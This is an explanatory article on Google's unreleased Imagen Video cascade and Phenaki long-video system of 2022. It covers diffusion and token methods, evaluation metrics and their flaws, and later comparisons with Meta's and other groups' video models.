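# Imagen Video and Phenaki: Google's unreleased text-to-video systems of October 2022

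## How video is generated from text, and Meta's Make-A-Video

On 29 September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, a text-to-video model, which generates a video from a written description called the prompt. In the first week of October Google presented two of its own, Imagen Video and Phenaki. Imagen Video made high-definition clips of about five seconds, while Phenaki made low-resolution videos that could run for minutes. Google published papers and sample videos but released neither model. Meta planned a public demo, according to Meta AI's *Introducing Make-A-Video* (2022).

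All of these systems built on image generation, which had advanced quickly in the previous two years. Its methods can be extended to video, though not easily.

### Why video is harder than images

An image model learns from pictures paired with captions, and the web supplies billions of such pairs. Captioned video is far scarcer. The largest annotated collection that *CogVideo* (Hong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites held 41,250 videos. In bigger collections, the text matched the footage only loosely and mostly described the scene rather than the action. Cutting a video into clips for training can also make a good caption inaccurate. Suppose a film of a person drinking is split into four clips of equal length, one showing a hand holding a glass and another showing the glass being put back on the table. If all four carry the caption "drinking", a model will learn a muddled idea of the word.

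Video also has many more pixels than a still image, 24 times as many for one second at 24 frames per second. In *Video Diffusion Models*, Ho, Salimans and colleagues (2022) wanted to model videos of hundreds or thousands of frames, but they trained on about 16 frames at a time to keep the computation manageable. The frames must be consistent with one another as well. If a model generates each frame separately, a dog's ears will change slightly from one frame to the next and the viewer will see flicker, even if each frame looks good on its own.

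### Diffusion, guidance and tokens

Two families of method competed in 2022. The first is diffusion. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from data. During training, the computer takes a clean video x, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

z = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

The mixture z is almost clean when α is close to 1 and almost pure noise when α is close to 0. The network receives z and the noise level, and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the noise actually added. The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the clean video, since x = (z − σε)/α. To generate a new video, the system starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this over tens or hundreds of steps. A single step would produce a blurry video, because the best guess from pure noise is an average of everything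 the prompt allows.

The prompt reaches the network through a text encoder, a language model that turns words into numbers. Its influence tends to be weak, and most systems strengthen it with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. They discard the caption (in their experiments, a class label) from a random fraction of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with the prompt and without it. At each step of generation the system makes both predictions and combines them:

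guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with the prompt) − w × (prediction without it)

If the network predicts noise of 0.6 for one pixel with the prompt and 0.4 without it, the prompt shifts the prediction by 0.2. With w = 0 there is no guidance, and the prediction stays at 0.6. With w = 2 it becomes 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0, which is 0.6 above the prediction without the prompt, or three times the original shift. Guided results follow the prompt more closely and look better individually, but they also resemble each other more.

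The second family works with video tokens. *VideoGPT* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version. An encoder compresses a video into a small grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each entry, or token, stands for a small patch of video, and a decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. The encoder and decoder together are called the tokenizer. In one set-up, the encoder shrank the height, width and number of frames by a factor of four each, a 64-fold reduction, so 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels became 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 512 entries. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, then learns to predict each token from those before it, using a mechanism called attention that lets elements of the sequence draw on others. Generating a video is then much like generating a sentence, except that the tokens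 must be decoded into pixels at the end.

Compression makes this affordable, but it has a price. Whatever detail the tokenizer throws away, the transformer cannot bring back.

### How researchers score generated video

Papers in this field lean on three automatic scores, and all three have known faults.

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network trained to classify photographs converts every image into a list of features. The scorer then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, as if they followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and computes

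‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower scores are better. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which applies the same formula to features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips. The CLIP score measures how closely the output matches the prompt. CLIP is a network that places images and texts in a common space, and for video the score is the similarity between the text and each frame, averaged over the frames. Higher CLIP scores are better.

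FID can't measure motion, because shuffling a video's frames leaves it unchanged. A lower FID also doesn't guarantee better images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined an image model that, when given more denoising steps, produced images that scored higher on a measure of individual quality but had a worse FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from the images drifting towards simple compositions with one subject, away from the cluttered photographs in the reference set.

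FVD was meant to measure motion but does so only weakly. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped every frame identically in one set of real videos. In another set, they warped each frame differently and slightly less strongly, which made the videos flicker badly. The flickering set had a slightly better FVD, at 310.52 against 317.10. They attribute this to I3D's training, in which recognising "playing saxophone" requires only spotting a saxophone, and the player's movements hardly matter. The problem is worse over longer durations, where FVD is "essentially blind" to content that repeats unrealistically, according to *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022). Scores also depend on the number of videos used, so Unterthiner and colleagues warned that models must be compared using equal sample sizes.

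Like FID, the CLIP score does not take the order of frames into account. CLIP was trained on captions of still images, and in the tests of *TC-Bench* (2024) its score was often low for videos that correctly completed the change the prompt asked for. The score agrees only modestly with human judgement of how well a video matches its text. *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.343, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Direct human comparisons therefore deserve more weight than any of these numbers.

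### The field in mid-2022

Google's Video Diffusion Models, from April 2022, was the first diffusion system to generate video from text. The standard network for image diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it. Ho and colleagues kept this design, but after each attention layer, which relates the parts of a frame to one another, they added a second attention layer, which relates each position to the same position in the other frames. They trained the network on 10 million captioned videos, in blocks of 16 frames at 64 × 64 pixels.

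Masking the time layers turns the network into an ordinary image model, so it can learn from still images and videos at once. When Ho and colleagues added eight independent images to every training video, FVD improved from about 202 to about 58. The images were frames from the same video collection, so the gain did not come from new content. They attributed it to steadier training, with more independent examples in each batch, and left the use of large image-only datasets to future work. Their tests of guidance showed the trade-off described above. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can recognise the samples with confidence, rose from 10.8 to 14.8, but FVD worsened from about 42 to about 164.

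CogVideo, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, followed in May 2022. It belonged to the token family, and its 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) made it very large for its time. Six billion of these came from an existing image model, CogView2. Hong and colleagues froze them and trained only the new parts, on 5.4 million captioned videos. Each frame took up 400 tokens. The system first generated five key frames. Hong and colleagues addressed the "drinking" problem by spacing these frames widely enough in training to cover a whole action. A second model then filled in the frames between. The result was a four-second clip of 32 frames, enlarged to 480 × 480 pixels.

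CogVideo also gives some idea of how much quality video loses when it is turned into tokens. On a benchmark of human actions, its output had an FVD of 109 when compared with the original videos, but only 60 when compared with the same videos after the tokenizer had encoded and decoded them. The tokenizer seems to account for a good part of the gap between CogVideo's output and the originals.

### Make-A-Video

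Both of these systems needed captioned video, but *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) did not. It was designed to learn what things look like and what people call them from captioned images, and how things move from video without text.

This is possible because two networks divide the work, linked by CLIP's numerical summaries of images. The first, the prior, turns the prompt into the kind of summary that CLIP would produce for a matching image. The second, the decoder, is a diffusion model that turns such a summary into pictures. Only the prior handles text, and it trains only on captioned images. The decoder can train on uncaptioned video because CLIP can summarise any picture. During this training, the decoder receives the summary of the video's first frame, according to the conference version of *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). When a user types a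 prompt, the prior supplies the summary instead.

Make-A-Video built its decoder by adding layers for time to an image model. It placed a one-dimensional convolution that runs across the frames after each two-dimensional convolution, a filter that slides over the image, and a temporal attention layer after each spatial one. This takes much less computation than processing space and time together. The new layers initially passed their input through unchanged, so at the start of video training the network produced 16 separate images that each matched the prompt, and it only had to learn to connect them. Unlike CogVideo, Make-A-Video also let the original image layers change along with the new ones.

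A finished clip passes through several models in turn:

1. The decoder makes 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels.
2. An interpolation model inserts four frames into each of the 15 gaps, for a total of 76.
3. A super-resolution model, which adds pixels to a smaller video, enlarges the frames to 256 × 256 while looking across time, so that the invented detail stays consistent.
4. A second super-resolution model enlarges each frame separately to 768 × 768. Memory and a shortage of high-resolution video ruled out a time-aware version, so the authors start every frame from the same noise to keep the details alike.

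A 76-frame video lasts four seconds at 19 frames per second, the rate given in the conference version. The networks together have about 9.6 billion parameters, close to CogVideo's total. For images, Meta used 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from a public web collection, after filtering out pornographic images, toxic captions and probable watermarks. For motion, it used about 10 million clips from each of two public video collections, ignoring any accompanying text.

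Singer and colleagues tested the system on MSR-VTT, a set of captioned clips, and UCF-101, a set of short videos of human activities. Neither the system nor CogVideo had trained on either set.

| Measure | CogVideo (English prompts) | Make-A-Video |
|---|---|---|
| FID on MSR-VTT (lower is better) | 23.59 | 13.17 |
| CLIP score on MSR-VTT (higher is better) | 0.2631 | 0.3049 |
| FVD on UCF-101 (lower is better) | 701.59 | 367.23 |
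| Inception Score on UCF-101 (higher is better) | 25.27 | 33.00 |

After further training on UCF-101, Make-A-Video's FVD dropped to 81.25, against 278 for the best earlier system in the comparison. Singer and colleagues were wary of this benchmark because FVD uses 16-frame clips, which last about half a second and are too short for practical use.

Human raters agreed with the scores. Meta's researchers collected 300 prompts by asking crowdworkers what they would like to see, and fixed the list before generating any videos. Raters saw pairs of videos in random order, and preferred Make-A-Video to CogVideo with English prompts 77 percent of the time for quality and 71 percent for faithfulness to the text. They preferred it to Video Diffusion Models 84 percent of the time for quality and 78 percent for faithfulness, but that comparison used only 28 prompts, all from Google's showcase page, which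 should have favoured Google, if anything.

The conference version of the Make-A-Video paper examines the source of the system's advantage over CogVideo by testing hybrids that join the image half of one system to the motion half of the other. With CogVideo's motion half, Make-A-Video's FID rose only from 13.96 to 14.09 and its CLIP score fell from 0.305 to 0.302, yet raters preferred the intact system 66 percent of the time. The motion half therefore mattered to people, though it hardly changed the two automatic scores. Replacing the image half did more damage on every measure, raising FID to 18.42 and the preference for the intact system to 74 percent. Much of Make-A-Video's lead thus came from making better pictures, as one would expect from a model trained on billions of captioned images. However, raters preferred Make-A-Video to the original CogVideo only 60 percent of the time, less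 often than they preferred it to either hybrid, so combining the systems may itself have done some harm.

Some of the later stages improved the video more than others. Raters preferred 256-pixel frames to 64-pixel ones in 92 percent of comparisons, 76 frames to 16 in 68 percent, and 768-pixel frames to 256-pixel ones in 60 percent. The shared noise in the last stage made almost no difference, with raters preferring it 51 percent of the time. After equal training, raters chose the version that started from a trained image model over one trained from scratch 63 percent of the time.

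Make-A-Video learns motion from videos without captions. Its paper acknowledges that the model therefore cannot connect words with anything visible only in moving pictures, such as whether a person is waving a hand from left to right or from right to left. A description of a still image contains little or no information about the hand's direction. The paper also leaves longer videos with several scenes and events to future work.

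## Imagen Video: high-definition clips from a chain of seven diffusion models

Google presented Imagen Video on 5 October 2022, six days after Meta's Make-A-Video. Unlike Make-A-Video, it learned from captioned video as well as captioned images. In *Imagen Video*, Ho, Chan and colleagues (2022) combined two earlier Google systems, the image generator Imagen and Video Diffusion Models. They kept Imagen's cascade, a chain in which one model makes a small picture and further models enlarge it in stages. The U-Net with added layers for time came from Video Diffusion Models.

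### One prompt through the cascade

One of Google's demonstration prompts was "Sprouts in the shape of text 'Imagen' coming out of a fairytale book." Imagen Video first encodes the prompt with T5-XXL, a large language model that Ho and colleagues kept frozen while they trained the video models. Make-A-Video needed an extra network, the prior, to translate a prompt into the summary of an image, but Google's image system, Imagen, had already worked without one. According to Google Research's page on Imagen, large frozen language models improved both the pictures and their match to the text. Ho and colleagues found the text encoder critical for video too.

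The base model then generates 16 tiny frames at 3 frames per second. These already span 5.3 seconds, the full length of the finished clip. Six super-resolution models take over from there. Three are temporal and add in-between frames, and three are spatial and add pixels. Google Research's *Imagen Video*, the project's web page, gives the order:

| Stage | Frames | Frame size | Frames per second | Pixels in the clip |
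|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 | 40 × 24 | 3 | 15,360 |
| Temporal | 32 | 40 × 24 | 6 | 30,720 |
| Spatial | 32 | 80 × 48 | 6 | 122,880 |
| Spatial | 32 | 320 × 192 | 6 | 1,966,080 |
| Temporal | 64 | 320 × 192 | 12 | 3,932,160 |
| Temporal | 128 | 320 × 192 | 24 | 7,864,320 |
| Spatial | 128 | 1280 × 768 | 24 | 125,829,120 |

The chain multiplies the number of pixels by 8,192, with 8 times as many frames and 1,024 times as many pixels in each frame. The base model therefore determines what is in the scene, where it is and roughly how it moves, and the other six models add detail that has to be consistent with its output.

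The later models still need the prompt to add detail. If plants spell out "Imagen" in a frame 40 pixels wide, each letter can be at most six or seven pixels wide, which is too small to show stems and leaves. All seven models receive the encoded text, a practice Ho and colleagues took from Imagen.

A single network would have to process 126 million pixels at every denoising step. Splitting the work among seven models keeps each one relatively simple and allows them to be trained independently, at the same time. The super-resolution models can also enlarge real footage or the output of other generators.

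### Design choices and the faults they address

Video can flicker when a system enlarges each frame separately, as Make-A-Video's last stage did. Every model in Imagen Video, including the last, processes its whole block of frames together. To reduce the computation this requires, Ho and colleagues limited their use of attention. Only the base model uses temporal attention, which relates every frame to every other so that an object can look the same at the end of a clip as at the beginning. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of frames, so 128 frames would need 64 times as many as 16. The super-resolution models instead use temporal convolutions, which relate only neighbouring frames. In early tests, temporal attention did not significantly improve these models, perhaps because the video they receive is already consistent from frame to frame. The last model also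 omits spatial attention. It trains on small crops but can generate full frames.

A cascade can also pass flaws from one model to the next. Each super-resolution model trains on real videos reduced to fewer pixels or frames but otherwise free of flaws. In use, it receives the previous model's output and may enlarge any flaws in it. Ho and colleagues therefore added random amounts of noise to the input during training and gave the model the noise level. The model learns to use its input as a rough guide rather than copy every detail. During generation, the system adds a small fixed amount of noise, enough to hide flaws while keeping most of the structure. Later systems kept the technique. *Snap Video* (2024) describes a two-stage cascade that uses it, with the noise level chosen by trial.

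Another difficulty was colour. The diffusion models described earlier predict the noise ε in a mixture z = αx + σε. At high resolutions, networks trained in this way improved slowly, and the overall colour of their videos shifted from frame to frame. Ho and colleagues had all seven models predict a blend of noise and video instead:

v = αε − σx

The clean video is then x = αz − σv. Substituting for z and v gives α²x + σ²x, which equals x because α² + σ² = 1.

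The advantage of v-prediction is greatest when the mixture is nearly all noise. If α is 0.1, σ is about 0.995. When a network predicts ε, the video estimate is x = (z − σε)/α, and dividing by 0.1 turns an error of 0.01 in the noise into an error of about 0.1 in the video. With v-prediction, an error of 0.01 stays at about 0.01. Ho and colleagues say the method provides numerical stability, but they do not identify a particular cause of the colour shifts.

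The Imagen Video paper compares the two methods on the model that enlarges frames from 80 × 48 to 320 × 192. After 200,000 training steps, the colours still shifted in the noise-predicting version but not in the other, whose FID also improved much faster. The comparison used FID on only the first frame of each clip because the noise-predicting version's FVD fluctuated too much to be useful. The only evidence for steadier colour is a set of sample frames.

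Strong guidance pushed pixel values outside their range of −1 to 1. Ho and colleagues apply the guidance formula to the predicted video, so if the prediction for one pixel is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.4 without it, a weight of 15 gives 16 × 0.6 − 15 × 0.4 = 3.6. Cutting this back to 1 gives the pixel maximum brightness, and when this happens to many pixels the picture looks saturated. Imagen's remedy was to clip the values to between −s and s, with the limit s chosen for each image, and then divide them all by s, but this did not help enough for video.

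Imagen Video addresses this with oscillating guidance, which keeps the weight high for the first steps and then alternates between a large value (such as 15) and a small one (such as 1). At a weight of 1, the same pixel comes to 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is within range. Ho and colleagues suggest that the high-weight steps keep the video faithful to the prompt while the low-weight steps limit saturation. At resolutions above 80 × 48, oscillation produced more visual faults and no gain, so they used it only in the base model and the next two stages. *Snap Video* reports that oscillating guidance consistently improved its samples too.

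All seven models trained on both still images and video. Google used 14 million captioned videos and 60 million captioned images of its own, plus the public LAION-400M image set, so images outnumbered videos by more than 30 to 1. The method came from Video Diffusion Models, but that system took its still images from its training videos. Imagen Video trained on a much wider range of images, and could learn from them what a watercolour looks like even if few of its videos showed one.

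### Larger models and faster sampling

Ho and colleagues trained the base model in three sizes: 500 million, 1.6 billion and 5.6 billion parameters. Measured on 4,096 videos, both FVD and CLIP score improved with each increase in size. This surprised them, because the Imagen researchers had found little benefit from enlarging the diffusion network for still images. They concluded that video is harder to model than still images, that performance had not yet levelled off, and that larger models would do better still.

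Three model sizes and two imperfect scores are weak evidence for a forecast, but later results from another group also show larger models scoring better. In *Snap Video*'s tests, enlarging a U-Net from 85 million to 284 million parameters cut its FVD from 45.94 to 23.76. Enlarging a transformer-based design from 500 million to 3.9 billion parameters cut its FVD from 27.79 to 12.31. Those tests also used very small frames (64 × 36 pixels), so they too concern the initial low-resolution video more than the final one.

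The complete cascade had 11.6 billion parameters and was slow. The base model took 256 denoising steps and each of the other six took 128, for a total of 1,024. Guidance doubled the work, since it required running the network twice at every step.

Ho and colleagues reduced this by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. They first trained a single model to reproduce the guided prediction in one run instead of two. Another model then learned to do in one step what its teacher did in two, and became the teacher for the next round. Five halvings would take 256 steps down to 8. V-prediction helps here too, because with so few steps, much depends on the first one, which starts from pure noise. There α is 0 and σ is 1, so predicting ε only means repeating the input, whereas v equals −x and the network has to predict the video.

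The distilled cascade used 8 steps per model, 56 in all. One batch took 35 seconds instead of 618, which is about 18 times faster. Computation fell by a factor of about 36, since each step now needed one model run instead of two.

Ho and colleagues measured quality using the CLIP score and CLIP R-Precision, the percentage of frames that CLIP matches to the right prompt rather than any other.

| Guidance in the base model | Steps: base / other models | CLIP score | R-Precision | Seconds per batch |
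|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 6 | 256 / 128 | 25.19 | 92.12 | 618 |
| Oscillating, 15 and 1 | 256 / 128 | 25.02 | 89.91 | 618 |
| Constant, 6 | 256 / 8 | 25.29 | 90.88 | 135 |
| Oscillating, 15 and 1 | 256 / 8 | 25.15 | 88.78 | 135 |
| Constant, 6 | 8 / 8 | 25.03 | 89.68 | 35 |
| Oscillating, 15 and 1 | 8 / 8 | 25.12 | 90.97 | 35 |
| Real videos | n/a | 24.27 | 86.18 | n/a |

With constant guidance, full distillation lowered the CLIP score by 0.16 and R-Precision by about 2.4 points. Both drops are small but exceed the variation between repeated runs. With oscillating guidance both scores rose slightly, by no more than chance would explain. (These CLIP scores use a scale of 0 to 100, while Make-A-Video's used 0 to 1. The prompts differed as well, so the two sets of results do not compare.)

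Every version of Imagen Video had a higher CLIP score than the real videos, but that score measures how well a clip matches its prompt, not how real it looks. Guidance pushes each clip towards a stronger match, whereas a real video of a dog in a park also contains things the caption leaves out, such as a bench, some litter and a passer-by. Ho and colleagues give essentially this explanation, saying that guidance shifts the output towards the metrics and away from accurately imitating the data.

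Once CLIP scores exceed those of real footage, a higher score is therefore no longer evidence of a better video. The scores can show that videos still matched their prompts after distillation, but they could easily fail to reflect a loss of sharpness or smoothness. Ho and colleagues also measured them at 320 × 192 pixels, before the last model multiplied the number of pixels by 16. They judged by eye that distillation caused no noticeable loss of quality.

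### What Google's samples showed

The published clips showed three abilities that stood out in 2022. Imagen Video could animate legible text, such as leaves falling on a lake to spell the system's name or brush strokes forming letters. It could animate styles learned mainly from still pictures, as in clips of a cat eating in the manner of Van Gogh and a flight over a watercolour forest. It could also rotate an object, such as a car made of sushi, while roughly keeping its shape, though Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the shape was not exactly consistent. They called the text reliable but did not report how often the system spelled words correctly.

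The larger gap is that the paper contains no human ratings or tests against other systems. It does not report results on UCF-101 or MSR-VTT, the two benchmarks Meta had used a week earlier. Google released neither the model nor its code, so outsiders mostly had to judge the model by clips Google had selected.

### Later comparisons

Several groups did so over the next two years. In *VideoGen*, a 2023 paper from the Chinese company Baidu, Li, Chu and colleagues found Imagen Video's frames "very blurry" compared with their own, despite the high resolution. A 1280 × 768 frame can hold fine detail, but the cascade did not always produce it. *Snap Video* reports flicker in published samples from four earlier systems, including Imagen Video.

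Meta ran a more careful test for its Emu Video model, which generates a still image from the prompt and then animates it. In *Emu Video*, Girdhar, Singh and colleagues (2023) took 55 prompts for which Google had published clips. For each prompt, five raters compared Google's clip with Meta's, and the majority decided. The researchers cropped the videos to the same square format, trimmed them to the same length and matched their frame rates so that raters could not recognise a system by its format. Raters preferred Emu Video 81.8 percent of the time for quality, mostly because its videos were sharper and moved more smoothly.

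Raters preferred Emu Video for faithfulness to the prompt only 56 percent of the time, or on 31 of 55 prompts, a margin that could easily be chance. Girdhar and colleagues point out that Google's prompts require written words in the video, a known weakness of models like theirs that generate images in compressed form. Prompts without this requirement might have given Emu Video a clearer lead. Google's clips also had an advantage in quality, because Google probably chose its best, while Meta did not select among its own. When raters compared the videos in their original formats, Emu Video's share rose to 90.9 percent for quality and 60.1 percent for faithfulness, so the cropping does not explain why Imagen Video lost.

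In the same study, Emu Video beat Make-A-Video on quality 96.8 percent of the time, a wider margin than over Imagen Video. This suggests indirectly that Google's clips were better than Make-A-Video's. However, the two comparisons used different prompts, and the Make-A-Video clips, which its developers supplied, had not been hand-picked, so some of the gap may come from Google's choice of samples.

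Bar-Tal, Chefer and colleagues (2024), also at Google, criticize the cascade design in *Lumiere*, arguing that a base model working at 3 frames per second loses fast motion that later models cannot recover. If a runner completes three strides a second, every frame shows the legs in the same position, so the next model has no evidence of whether they moved. The temporal models have to fill in the missing motion, and since each processes only a short stretch of time, the motion generated for one moment may not fit the next. As an example, Bar-Tal and colleagues point to Imagen Video's clips of walking and other repetitive motion, in which the movement does not keep a regular pattern. They also argue that cascades in general still produce errors because the later models are trained on real frames but run on generated ones, though adding noise to the input was meant to reduce this problem.

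Lumiere's base model instead generates all 80 frames of a five-second clip at once, at 16 frames per second. Bar-Tal and colleagues assessed their own model in a study with 109 prompts and about 400 judgements per question for each rival. Raters preferred Lumiere to Imagen Video and four other text-to-video systems, both for the videos themselves and for their match to the prompt. Bar-Tal and colleagues found a reasonable amount of motion in Imagen Video's clips but lower visual quality, while Gen-2 and Pika, two commercial products of 2023, made sharp videos with little motion.

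Lumiere dropped the temporal stages but kept a spatial one, and enlarging a small video is still a useful way to save computation. *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes noise at low resolution, then refines the result at high resolution. It also processes the video in chunks and uses fewer denoising steps for the later chunks. Together these measures made the system 107.5 times faster than the model it was built on.

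## Phenaki: long videos from a sequence of prompts

An anonymous paper about Phenaki began to circulate online on 29 September 2022, the day Meta announced Make-A-Video. The Decoder reported at the time that the authors had withheld their names because the paper was under review for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The newsletter Synthedia called the project "a bit of a mystery". Google's authorship became public in the first week of October. *Phenaki* (Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues, 2022) lists a team mostly from Google Brain, one of the company's research groups.

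Phenaki produces video at only 128 × 128 pixels and 8 frames per second, far below Imagen Video's output. But a user can write a series of prompts, each describing the next stage of a story, and get one continuous video that lasts for minutes.

### A tokenizer for video of any length

Phenaki belongs to the token family, like CogVideo. Earlier token systems compressed video in one of two ways. Some encoded every frame separately, which works for videos of any length but uses many tokens on things that hardly change between frames. Others compressed a whole block of frames together, which saves tokens but fixes the length of the video.

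Phenaki's tokenizer, C-ViViT, avoids both problems. It cuts the first frame into squares of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. It then takes the remaining frames in pairs, so that each later patch covers the same square in two successive frames. A clip of 11 frames therefore consists of one single frame and five pairs:

(1 + 5) × 16 × 16 = 1,536 tokens

Encoding 10 frames one at a time would take 10 × 256 = 2,560 tokens. C-ViViT encodes 11 frames with 40 percent fewer tokens.

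The patches then pass through two sets of attention layers. In the first set, every patch draws on all the others in the same frame or pair. The second set uses causal attention across time, which means a patch can draw on earlier frames but not later ones. The tokenizer's codebook has 8,192 entries.

Because no token depends on later frames, the encoder can stop after any pair of frames, or after the first frame alone. It can treat a photograph as a one-frame video, so the same network could train on both captioned images and captioned videos. The model can also animate a photograph supplied as the opening frame, which Villegas and colleagues tried with pictures from their own phones.

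The Phenaki researchers compared C-ViViT with tokenizers that encode each frame separately, measuring how well each one reconstructed real clips after compressing them. The best single-frame tokenizer produced slightly better individual frames, with an FID of 3.4 against C-ViViT's 4.5. C-ViViT did much better on FVD, scoring 65.78 against 166.6.

Training rewarded C-ViViT for matching the features of I3D, the same network that FVD relies on, which may have improved its FVD. The reward alone doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers gave the single-frame tokenizers a similar reward, their FVD became slightly worse, rising from 166.6 to 173.1 in the better one. It may still have helped C-ViViT more than it could help a tokenizer without access to neighbouring frames.

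### Filling in the tokens

CogVideo and VideoGPT predict tokens one after another, so a longer clip needs more steps. Phenaki uses a method from MaskGIT, an image generator, which predicts many tokens at once. During training, the computer hides a random share of a clip's tokens, and the transformer guesses them from the visible tokens and the prompt, which it receives through a T5 encoder, as Imagen Video does. Training minimises

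−Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens, prompt)

summed over the hidden tokens. If the transformer gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6.

To generate a clip, the system starts with all 1,536 tokens hidden. The transformer predicts them all, keeps some of the predictions (in MaskGIT, those with the highest confidence) and hides the rest again. In the next round it predicts the hidden tokens again, guided by the ones it kept. Phenaki typically uses 12 to 48 rounds, and more rounds generally give better videos. Predicting one token at a time would take 1,536 steps, at least 32 times as many.

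The main model had 1.8 billion parameters, compared with Imagen Video's 11.6 billion. Training took less than five days and used about 15 million captioned videos, 50 million captioned images and the LAION-400M dataset.

### Story mode

All of Phenaki's training clips lasted 1.4 seconds. It makes longer videos by continuing from its own output:

1. The model generates 11 frames from the first prompt and decodes them into pixels.
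2. C-ViViT encodes the last 5 frames again, the first of them alone and the other four in pairs. This gives 3 × 256 = 768 tokens.
3. The user keeps the prompt or replaces it with the next one.
4. The transformer holds those 768 tokens fixed and fills in the other 768, which become 6 new frames.
5. The process repeats from step 2.

The system has to decode the last frames of the old clip and encode them again. It can't skip this step by reusing the old tokens, because those describe pairs of frames, and the transformer's first 256 tokens must describe a single still frame.

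Suppose every pass uses an 11-frame window and carries over 5 frames, the number the paper describes as typical. Each pass after the first then adds 6 frames, or 0.75 seconds at 8 frames per second. A two-minute video has 960 frames. The first pass supplies 11, and the other 949 take 159 more passes, for a total of 160. At 48 rounds per pass, that is 7,680 runs of the transformer, or about twice as many with guidance.

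Under these settings the model has access to only the last 5 frames, or five eighths of a second of video, and to none of the earlier prompts. A sample story on the project's web page, Google Research's *Phenaki*, includes the prompts "An elephant walks into the backyard" and "The backyard becomes empty." If a later prompt had brought the elephant back, the model would have had to generate a new one, with no record of the old animal's size or colour. The prompts in these stories often repeat the setting, as in "The camera zooms into the lion's face, inside the office", which makes sense if the model can't use older frames or prompts to determine where the lion is.

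Five frames are still enough to constrain what comes next. In one of the paper's examples, a teddy bear swims in the ocean at San Francisco, goes under water and swims among colourful fish. The fourth prompt is "A panda bear is swimming under water", and the teddy bear morphs into a panda, rather than the video cutting to a new shot or a panda swimming into view. Villegas and colleagues note that the model usually takes the shortest path to the new prompt, which in this case means changing the bear already in the middle of the picture.

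### Results

The sample videos are the strongest evidence for story mode. The main text of the conference version, *Phenaki* (Villegas, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2023), describes story mode but gives no scores or human ratings for it, and the measurements it does report are of short clips.

One test compared Phenaki with NUWA, an earlier text-to-video system, on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions. NUWA, unlike Phenaki, had received extra training on that collection. For this comparison, Villegas and colleagues built a smaller version of Phenaki with 0.9 billion parameters, the same number as NUWA. Phenaki did better on a Fréchet distance computed from whole clips, scoring 3.84 against NUWA's 7.05. It did worse on ordinary FID, at 37.74 against 28.46, and two older systems also beat it on that measure. Phenaki's motion may have been closer to that of the real clips and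 its individual images less close, though earlier tests of such scores give reason to doubt that they measure motion well.

These numbers also come from a different set-up than the paper's sample videos. For the Kinetics test, the researchers used 12 rounds and a guidance strength of 0.1. For the sample videos, they used the larger model with 48 rounds and a guidance strength of 12. Strong guidance tends to worsen FVD, so the sample videos might not have scored as well.

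Another experiment varied the share of still images in the training data.

| Training data | FVD, video | CLIP score, video | FID, still images | CLIP score, still images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 168.9 | 0.298 | 53.9 | 0.240 |
| 80% video, 20% images | 198.4 | 0.303 | 29.4 | 0.289 |
| 50% video, 50% images | 239.7 | 0.302 | 30.5 | 0.287 |

Adding images to the training data made the still pictures much better and the videos worse by FVD. Nearly all of the benefit came with the first 20 percent. Raising the share of images to half brought no further gain on still images and raised FVD by another 41 points. Villegas and colleagues used the mix of 80 percent video and 20 percent images for their main model. They also report better agreement between text and video, but the CLIP score rose by only 0.005. A more convincing benefit is that the model could animate a panda in the style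 of a pencil drawing, although its training videos contained no stylised footage.

In Video Diffusion Models, by contrast, training on still images had improved FVD. Those images were added to the training videos, whereas Phenaki's replaced some of the videos, which may explain the difference.

The test closest to story mode was video prediction on Kinetics-600, a larger version of the same collection. The model received 5 real frames and had to produce the next 11, without a text prompt. Phenaki's FVD was 36.4, much better than CogVideo's 109.2 but behind four other systems, including Video Diffusion Models at 16.2. In a similar test with videos of a robot arm pushing objects, it came sixth of twelve. Villegas and colleagues call these results competitive for a model not designed for prediction, and point out that it lacks the skip connections of a U-Net, which carry detail from a network's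 early layers directly to its late ones. That is fair, but Phenaki also continues from 5 frames some 159 times in a two-minute story, building on its own flawed frames instead of real ones.

### Was it the first?

In October 2022, *Phenaki* claimed to be the first paper to study generating video from prompts that change over time. The conference version limited the claim to "open domain" prompts, which can describe any subject rather than one limited world such as a video game. The conference's listing of the paper still has the broader wording.

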